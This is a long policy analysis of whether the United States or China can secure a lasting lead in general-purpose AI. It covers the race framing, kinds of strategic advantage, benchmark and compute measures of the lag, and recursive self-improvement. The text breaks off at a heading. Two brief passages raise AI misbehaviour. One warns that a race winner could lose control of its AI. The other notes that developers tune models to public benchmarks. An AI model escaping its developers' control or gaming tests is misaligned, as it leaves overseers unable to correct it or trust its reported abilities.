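# Can the United States or China Secure a Lasting Lead in General-Purpose AI?

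## What a secure lead in AI would require

General-purpose AI can do a wide range of mental work, from writing software to proving theorems, whereas older systems each did one narrow task. A handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems, and many people in both countries expect whichever side comes out ahead to gain lasting power over the other. Much of that expectation concerns two further stages of the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as skilled people, and a few researchers think it already exists. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

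Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are very large neural networks that developers build using chips, data and research. Developers train and run them on thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, and this computing capacity is called compute. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text and other data, most of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers after each wrong guess. In post-training, it practises tasks, such as repairing a program, and adjusts toward the attempts that succeeded. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Research improves the methods at every step, and it also uses compute because researchers have to test their ideas at scale. Many leaders of frontier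 companies trust in scaling laws, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes as performance rising at a predictable rate as model size, data and computing power grow.

As of December 2026, American companies have the most capable AI models. On Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*; recent estimates put the lag at six to nine months. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and has lately tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent such chips to Chinese firms. American companies have also made their models harder to distil. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy much of its ability cheaply. *Fighting Hubris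 in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the United States and its partners on eight layers of the technology. It finds the American-led group dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications, and China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. Chinese policy also strongly emphasises diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its armed forces. The two countries' presidents have begun to discuss AI at their meetings.

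### How the contest became a race

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in theory, but American defence and technology circles paid more attention to the ambition. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. In 2021 a US national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called for much higher military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials at first worried about misuse of AI by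 anyone, but their concern narrowed to China and what it might do if it reached AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls. The Trump administration continued the race but dropped much of the regulation. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

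Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced who promoted this framing, and one of the four described the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook cited the Chinese threat when he argued before the Senate against limits on facial recognition. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare wins; his company received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Another group adopted the race framing because they feared AGI. It included research centres such as RAND, whose work the foundation Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, as the magazine discloses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors accept that some of these people believed what they said. Evidence that people profited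 from promoting a claim is a good reason to check it, but cannot show that the claim is false.

### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that whoever wins in AI wins lasting power, so the United States must lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and describes it as starting from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI. Once AI does most of that research, a state's pace of progress depends on how good its best AI already is, so the leader improves fastest and even a small gap widens until nobody can close it. The leader then turns its AI to military work, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to undercut nuclear deterrence. With these it can force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack, and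 make its lead permanent.

Even a modest chance of permanent subordination to a rival would justify a large effort to avoid it. The fear in Washington is of a rival surge, a rapid, unchecked Chinese advance that closes the gap or overtakes the leader. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a milder case for a lead in 2024, proposing that a group of democracies pull ahead and then offer other states a share of the benefits in return for reform. In September 2026 he added that a large lead would leave room for pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. On this view, the size of their lead limits how much democracies can slow down.

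The opposite claim is that primacy is unstable and breeds hubris. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* traces the hubris to a belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its lead through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier models. People who believe this assume that other governments will trade away sovereignty for American technology, and they pay less attention to the layers in which China is strong. In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt raised a separate worry about cost, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger. According to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation with commentary, they think a great power can manage only two of three things at once: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. They point out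 that in 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence.

Rendall and colleagues add that the race itself is dangerous. At most one side can win, and that side may be China. The competition could also start a war, and the winner could lose control of the AI it has built. Like supporters of the dominance doctrine, they think AI could become enormously powerful. The two camps disagree about whether a leader's advantage would grow faster than its rival's countermeasures and its own mistakes, and about whether anyone could control such powerful AI.

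### Four kinds of advantage

People on both sides of this argument tend to use "winning" to mean four different things. A lead is how far one state's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured by how many months the follower would need to match what the leader has now. It isn't settled how many months would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, none of them had a clear answer.

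Primacy means that one state is clearly ahead of every other in AI and in the power it draws from AI. A state can lead without having primacy, for example if its rival uses slightly weaker models in far more factories and military units.

Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the level required changes over time, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Such an advantage also takes more than the ability to destroy, as the United States and Russia could each wreck the other but neither dominates the other.

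A stable advantage is a lead that lasts because no rival can overturn it or gain by trying, and the leader does not undo it. Such a lead must meet two conditions. First, a rival that knew exactly what the leader had, and was free to use every means open to it, including theft, sabotage and war, would still fail to catch up and would judge the attempt not worth making. Second, the leader would still hold its advantage years later if everyone left it alone. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which began in 1945, was not stable by this standard, because it ended with the first Soviet bomb test in 1949.

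A stable advantage can fall well short of world domination, as long as the weaker state finds its position tolerable. Even a decisive advantage can be unstable. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the race might be unable to maintain order at home.

### The security dilemma

A state that builds up its capabilities for fear of falling behind can alarm its rival even if it has no hostile intentions. The rival cannot tell whether the build-up is defensive, and since a wrong guess could be fatal, it prepares for the worst. The first state then sees those preparations as proof that its fear was justified. In this cycle, known as a security dilemma, two governments can escalate a long way without either wanting a fight.

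AI makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot count capabilities as they count missiles, and even developers measure them imprecisely. The same data centre can be used for drug research one week and cyberattacks the next. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) gives a small example in the reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced to comply with American export controls. American officials took the model as evidence that the controls were leaking and should be tightened, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that the blockade had failed and that China should do without American suppliers. The paper studied public statements rather than military action, but each interpretation supported the kind of policy that alarmed the other side. Rhodium Group's *The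 Real Stakes of the AI Race* goes further, forecasting that harsher American measures will drive a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

The most extreme option is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using that danger as a deterrent, under a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to seize AI dominance. The proposal was surprising from Wang, who two months earlier had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the AI war.

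Restraint is possible if the two states are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. In that case they lack confidence in each other, and the usual remedy is verification, which involves checking by inspection or technical means that each side is keeping the agreement. But if one side would rather win than have both hold back, it will want to break the agreement even when it trusts the other to comply.

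### Five conditions and their arithmetic

For a lead in AI to become a secure advantage over the other power, five things must all be true.

1. There is a lead, on abilities that matter.
2. It lasts. Copying, theft and the rival's own research do not close the gap before the leader can use it.
3. It turns into power over a nuclear-armed rival. Better models have to yield enough military or economic strength to move a state that can still destroy the leader's cities.
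4. The rival cannot stop or offset it, whether by sabotage, by withholding minerals, or by building up other strengths that cancel the advantage.
5. The leader keeps control of its AI and its own judgement.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks much the same questions about Amodei's case for an American lead: how large the lead is, how long it lasts, how a marginally better model becomes military domination, how China would react, and why the United States should expect to control AI that powerful. He thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the steps in his argument more than he demonstrates them.

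Suppose that each condition has a 70% chance of holding and that the five are independent, so that the truth of one says nothing about the others. The chance that all of them hold is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. At 90% each the result is 59%, and even odds overall would take about 87% on every condition. A person can find each step likely and still have to conclude that the whole is unlikely.

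However, meeting one condition can make others more or less likely to hold. If recursive self-improvement works as the dominance doctrine expects, a lead would be larger, last longer and convert more easily into power, so the first three conditions would tend to be met together. But the closer a lead comes to being decisive, the more reason the rival has to act before it is complete, and the less time the leader may feel it can spare for safety. Meeting the third condition can therefore make the fourth and fifth less likely to hold. If each condition has a 70% probability and nothing is known about how they are linked, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%. The sound method is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming all the earlier ones hold, then multiply the estimates.

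The 70% figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the probability of any of the five conditions. A sceptic could also lower the total at will by splitting the argument into more conditions. The product is therefore not a forecast, but it can show where an argument is weakest, because the chance of all five conditions holding can never exceed the chance of the least likely one. If four conditions are at 95% and one is at 20%, each estimated in the same step-by-step way, the total is about 16%, almost the same as before. Making the four strong conditions certain would raise it only to 20%, while raising the weak one to 40% would double it.

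## Measuring who leads and by how much

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, so the first of the five conditions, that a lead exists, appears to hold. Other public estimates vary more widely. President Trump said in September 2026 that the American lead was one to two years, whereas an article in The Cipher Brief in April had put it at two to three months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in July that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Political interest may explain some of the spread, since a president looks better if the lead is large, while people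 who want tighter controls on China can argue for them more easily if it is small. But disinterested analysts disagree too, because "ahead" can refer to test scores, to the chips and money behind the models, or to how widely people use them.

### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as science questions or faulty programs to repair, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. An index combines many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, whose index showed the 65-to-47 gap in November, decides how much each benchmark counts in its index. It had just changed its method, as Tom's Hardware notes. Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, so part of the gap's recent widening may come from the new method.

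News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the top models, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. A month later, the two Artificial Analysis scores were 28% apart.

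These percentages are not comparable, because each depends on where its scale starts. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 157.3, or 3.2% lower. But Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, so that two reference models would score 130 and 150. If it had subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 8.3%, though the models would be just as capable.

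Easy tests can also hide a gap between models. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared American models with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95% or more on three sets of school mathematics competition problems. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't easily train models for it.

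Epoch AI and CAISI both try to correct for easy tests by estimating difficulty from the results themselves. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, so solving it counts for more. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

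The same approach can convert a gap in scores into a difference in success rates. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

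### From a score gap to a time gap

Months are easier to compare across indexes than points. To convert a score gap into a time gap, take the follower's best score, find the date on which the leader first reached it, and count forward to the follower's release:

lag = follower's release date − date the leader first scored as high.

Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026 allow a worked example with Kimi K3, which had the highest Chinese score at that point.

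| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to match or exceed Kimi K3's score of 157.3. It came out 133 days before Kimi K3, which makes the lag 4.4 months. This may be slightly too low, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than Kimi K3 and American developers could have passed 157.3 earlier. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored just below 157.3, gives a lag of 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line for the best models crosses 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

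Error in the scores affects the estimated lag more than the choice between these methods does. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, the first American model to match it was GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag is about seven months. If it is at the top, the first match was GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and the lag is under three months. The American scores also have errors, so a reported change in the lag from five months to four could easily be due to error.

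The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3 still had the highest Chinese score on 13 August, but the time since American models had passed that level had grown from 4.4 months to 5.3. The lag grows daily until a better Chinese model comes out, so it is smallest just after a big Chinese release. Averaging over several years avoids this problem. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14.

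The lag in months also depends on how fast the best scores are rising. Before September 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year. Since then, with models that reason through a problem before answering, they have risen by about 14 points a year. The 5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 equals about four and a half months at the newer rate and ten months at the older one. The lag in months could therefore fall by half even if Chinese developers stayed just as far behind in ability.

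All of these figures are backward-looking. Forecasting when China will match today's best American model can give a much longer gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) projected that Chinese models would take until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. That is a gap of 11 months, roughly twice the article's backward-looking figure for Kimi K3. The forecast assumes that the Chinese trend continues unchanged.

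### Why careful estimates disagree

The choice of tests has the largest effect on the measured gap. In July, scaling01 applied the backward-looking method to the Artificial Analysis index and found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong at both. Moonshot's own launch figures for Kimi K3 covered 35 benchmarks, including 24 that tested agents or vision and none that tested hacking. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But in Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

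CAISI found the same pattern with V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but on CAISI's it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so its findings deserve some scrutiny. However, it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and Epoch's independent index shows nearly the same lag, with GPT-5 again the first American model to reach V4 Pro's score. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's comparison implies a lag of six months and Epoch's scores imply seven.

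The size of the lead also varies by skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a four-month-old American model. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a four-month gap on short hacking tasks. Across the open models it tested, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 still significantly below the latest American models.

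Some developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many companies, which buy training data for the tests on which they trail. American firms do it too, and the comparison would still be fair if both sides did it equally. But Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public benchmarks probably understate the American lead.

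Counting unreleased models would also lengthen the estimated American lead. Every calculation above uses public release dates, but companies finish models earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the general public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June, three and a half months later. Chinese companies tend to release faster, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which adds two months to the American lead for this reason. That adjustment is one writer's personal estimate, and outsiders can't check what either side has in its laboratories.

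Two other comparisons are easy to confuse with the national gap. The first is the gap between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI put at four months on average for early 2026. Some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed, so this figure can differ from China's lag. The second is the gap between individual companies. By mid-August, Kimi K3 had a higher Epoch score than any model from Meta, xAI or, by a tiny margin, Google, so the American lead on that index belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. A newer test from the training-data company Surge AI, which gives models 60 software tasks that require an experienced engineer's judgement, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%, but Google's and Meta's models scored slightly below Kimi.

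### Compute, chips, money and electricity

Analysts estimate compute by counting the advanced chips a company owns or rents and multiplying by their speed. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, when he was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at between 10 and 100 times. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

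Each further step in a model's ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last step took, so sixteen times the compute does not make a model sixteen times better. IFP calculates that the advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. The measured lead is about half the 13 months, and IFP attributes the shortfall mainly to distillation.

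A count of chips doesn't measure how well engineers use them or what share goes to research rather than to serving customers. But it does reflect how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast it can run them, which benchmarks don't measure because they test one copy at a time. If the two countries had equally good models, the one with 16 times the compute could still run far more copies.

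A country's chip output depends on how many chips it makes and how much each can do. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. In low-precision arithmetic, which is enough for much AI work, the Huawei chip performs 2 thousand trillion operations a second and the Nvidia chip 35 to 50 thousand trillion. On this measure, it would take roughly 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Many AI tasks depend more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, where Nvidia's advantage is only about fivefold. Epoch AI's November analysis found that Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

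Investment figures usually count private funding deals. The Stanford AI Index put these at $285.9 billion for the United States, according to Caixin Global. Comparing that with the Chinese total can mislead, because private deals leave out state funds and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Sales are a rough alternative. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, but most of the six give their best models away, so their low sales are partly a choice. Stock prices can be far higher than investment or sales would suggest. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth $65 billion by July 2026.

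China's strongest input appears to be electricity, as it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that national output doesn't measure how much power is available for AI. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips that China doesn't have. Qian thinks advanced chips and memory currently limit Chinese AI more than power does.

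### Adoption, and why it may matter more than being first

People measure adoption by counting users, downloads, spending or the share of firms that use AI. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week, according to 80,000 Hours. DW reports that businesses, government services and consumer device makers in China widely use domestic open models. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. These are goals, though, and Qian thinks foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

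Chinese models have also spread abroad because they are cheap and open. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that wide use also helps Chinese developers improve their models faster. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the trend a security risk and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

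The price gap between American and Chinese models shrinks when the American model is a cheaper one. In a test described by El Financiero, seven models each built the same online coffee shop, and most of the shops worked fully. The build cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, but $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model and $4.08 with Alibaba's. CAISI compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

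Such figures are hard to add up. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, so nobody else sees how much the firm uses it, and some downloads may never be used. It's also unclear whether American adoption of Chinese models shows Chinese or American strength. China gains influence and perhaps future customers, while American firms get work done more cheaply. Counting users by the model's country of origin can therefore favor one country while counting by who benefits favors the other.

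The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case that diffusion matters more than being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity only as many different industries reorganise around them, which takes decades. In his view, the country that spreads the technology most widely therefore gains most, wherever it was invented, and a country does not rise by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering across American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and in important parts of the chip industry, but the United States spread computing more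 widely through its economy. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, because successful countries trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and linked them to industry.

If Ding is right, a lag of six months at the frontier matters little in a process that takes decades. His theory doesn't necessarily favour China, because he has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. His cases also concern long-run economic growth, so they can't rule out a sudden military advantage from a model that only one side has. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because it reaches users over existing networks and can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. That would shorten the process Ding describes and make a head start of a few months more valuable.

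### A checklist for claims about who is ahead

1. Does the claim concern ability, resources or use? Twice the electricity is not twice the AI.
2. Which models does it compare, and on what date? A lag measured just after a Chinese release will be unusually small.
3. Who chose the tests, and could the developers have trained for them? Results on private tests deserve more weight.
4. If the gap is a percentage, how many months does it represent?
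5. Do the months run back to when the leader passed this level, or forward to when the follower will catch up?
6. How large is the error? For a single model it can easily be two months either way.
7. Does the claim count unreleased models, and if so, how does the speaker know about them?

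## Estimating how long a lead lasts

How long the American lead lasts depends on how fast American developers improve their models and how fast Chinese developers copy or match each improvement. From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by between four and 14 months, and the gap did not keep growing. Anyone who expects a lasting lead therefore has to explain why that pattern will change. The usual explanation is that AI will soon do most of the research that improves AI.

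### What makes a lead grow

A company with more compute can train larger models and test more ideas at once. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. This loop is stronger in the United States, because the leading Chinese companies earn far less and mostly give their best models away.

Recursive self-improvement adds another loop, in which each model helps to build a better one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop, in which AI designs better algorithms, from slower loops in which AI also designs better chips or, with robots, builds more of them. A software loop could run in existing data centres, so it would favour the country that already has the best models and the most compute. Building chips also takes factories, materials and power, so China's industrial base would matter more in the slower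 loops.

### The condition for a runaway

AI research speeds itself up only if each gain in ability adds more to the pace of research than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this condition with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Written as a percentage growth rate, it is

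growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Here A is the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of compute, and C is the amount of compute. The constant δ sets the overall pace, while λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers rarely make twice the progress. Finally, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

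If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. To illustrate, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes the growth rate about 23% higher. If the two values are swapped, each doubling makes it about 19% lower. Small errors in measuring λ and β could therefore reverse the prediction. The equation covers AI that does more research with the same compute, but not AI that becomes more intelligent, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

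Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency on a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he argues that the equation leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chip patterns could take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of the work and would probably run out of improvements soon. If the generation time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any date.

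Ord sketches a plausible course in which progress accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into much faster exponential growth and finally levels off near some ceiling. Once the leading country slows down near the ceiling, a follower still on the steep part of the curve can close the gap. Recursive self-improvement could therefore produce a very large lead that later disappears, unless the leader has used it in the meantime or has a higher ceiling. A government also cannot tell in advance which course it is on, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

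The equation also shows why compute and acceleration affect a lead differently. If two countries had equal compute and followed the same curve, the follower would reach each level the same number of months late, however steep the curve became. The delay would grow if the leader had more compute. If λ were 0.5, a country with 16 times its rival's compute would climb from one level to the next four times as fast.

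### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risk. It spent 11 weeks interviewing the people who build Anthropic's models and studying the company's internal test scores and data on how it trains its AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It ruled out extra compute as the cause, and thought that neither a burst of hiring nor one big discovery could explain why the speed-up had lasted so long.

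Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. It also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

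A doubling of speed can lengthen a lead if only one side has it, even though it falls short of a runaway. Suppose a leader starts six months ahead and then doubles its pace while the follower keeps to the old one. After a year, the follower needs another 18 months to reach the leader's current level. But the leader passed the follower's current level only nine months ago, so a backward-looking estimate would miss half of the delay.

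The example assumes that the follower gets no help from AI, which is unlikely to stay true for long. If Chinese models are some months behind, they should be able to speed up Chinese research after the same delay. The leader would then gain extra time only during that delay, unless China lacked the compute to run enough copies of its models.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, reports that they now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach 27 hours.

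If both countries are on the same trend, the ratio between their horizons is

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time).

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader's horizon is 2^1.67, or about 3.2, times as long as the follower's. The table applies the same six-month lag to other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Ratio of horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
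|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 | 23 hours |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 1 month | 64 | 25 minutes |

In the bottom row, the leader's AI can do a job that takes a skilled person more than three working days, while the follower's can only do jobs that take less than half an hour. The lag is six months in both this row and the second. Slower progress narrows the gap in ability, and if horizons took two years to double, a six-month lag would hardly matter.

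If each doubling of speed takes less time than the last, the leader's advantage in speed grows even when the follower stays the same amount of time behind. Ord recounts a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and so on. After three and a half years, a leader has twice the computing speed of a follower six months behind. Four and a half months later, the leader has eight times the speed of the follower, which is still six months behind.

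Time horizons are a rough guide to what such gaps mean in practice. METR's range for a single model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so a threefold ratio between two models could partly be noise. The rapid trend may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks.

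Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the practical gap between the two countries is also growing more slowly than the table implies. His data do not cover Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up.

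### What makes a lead shrink

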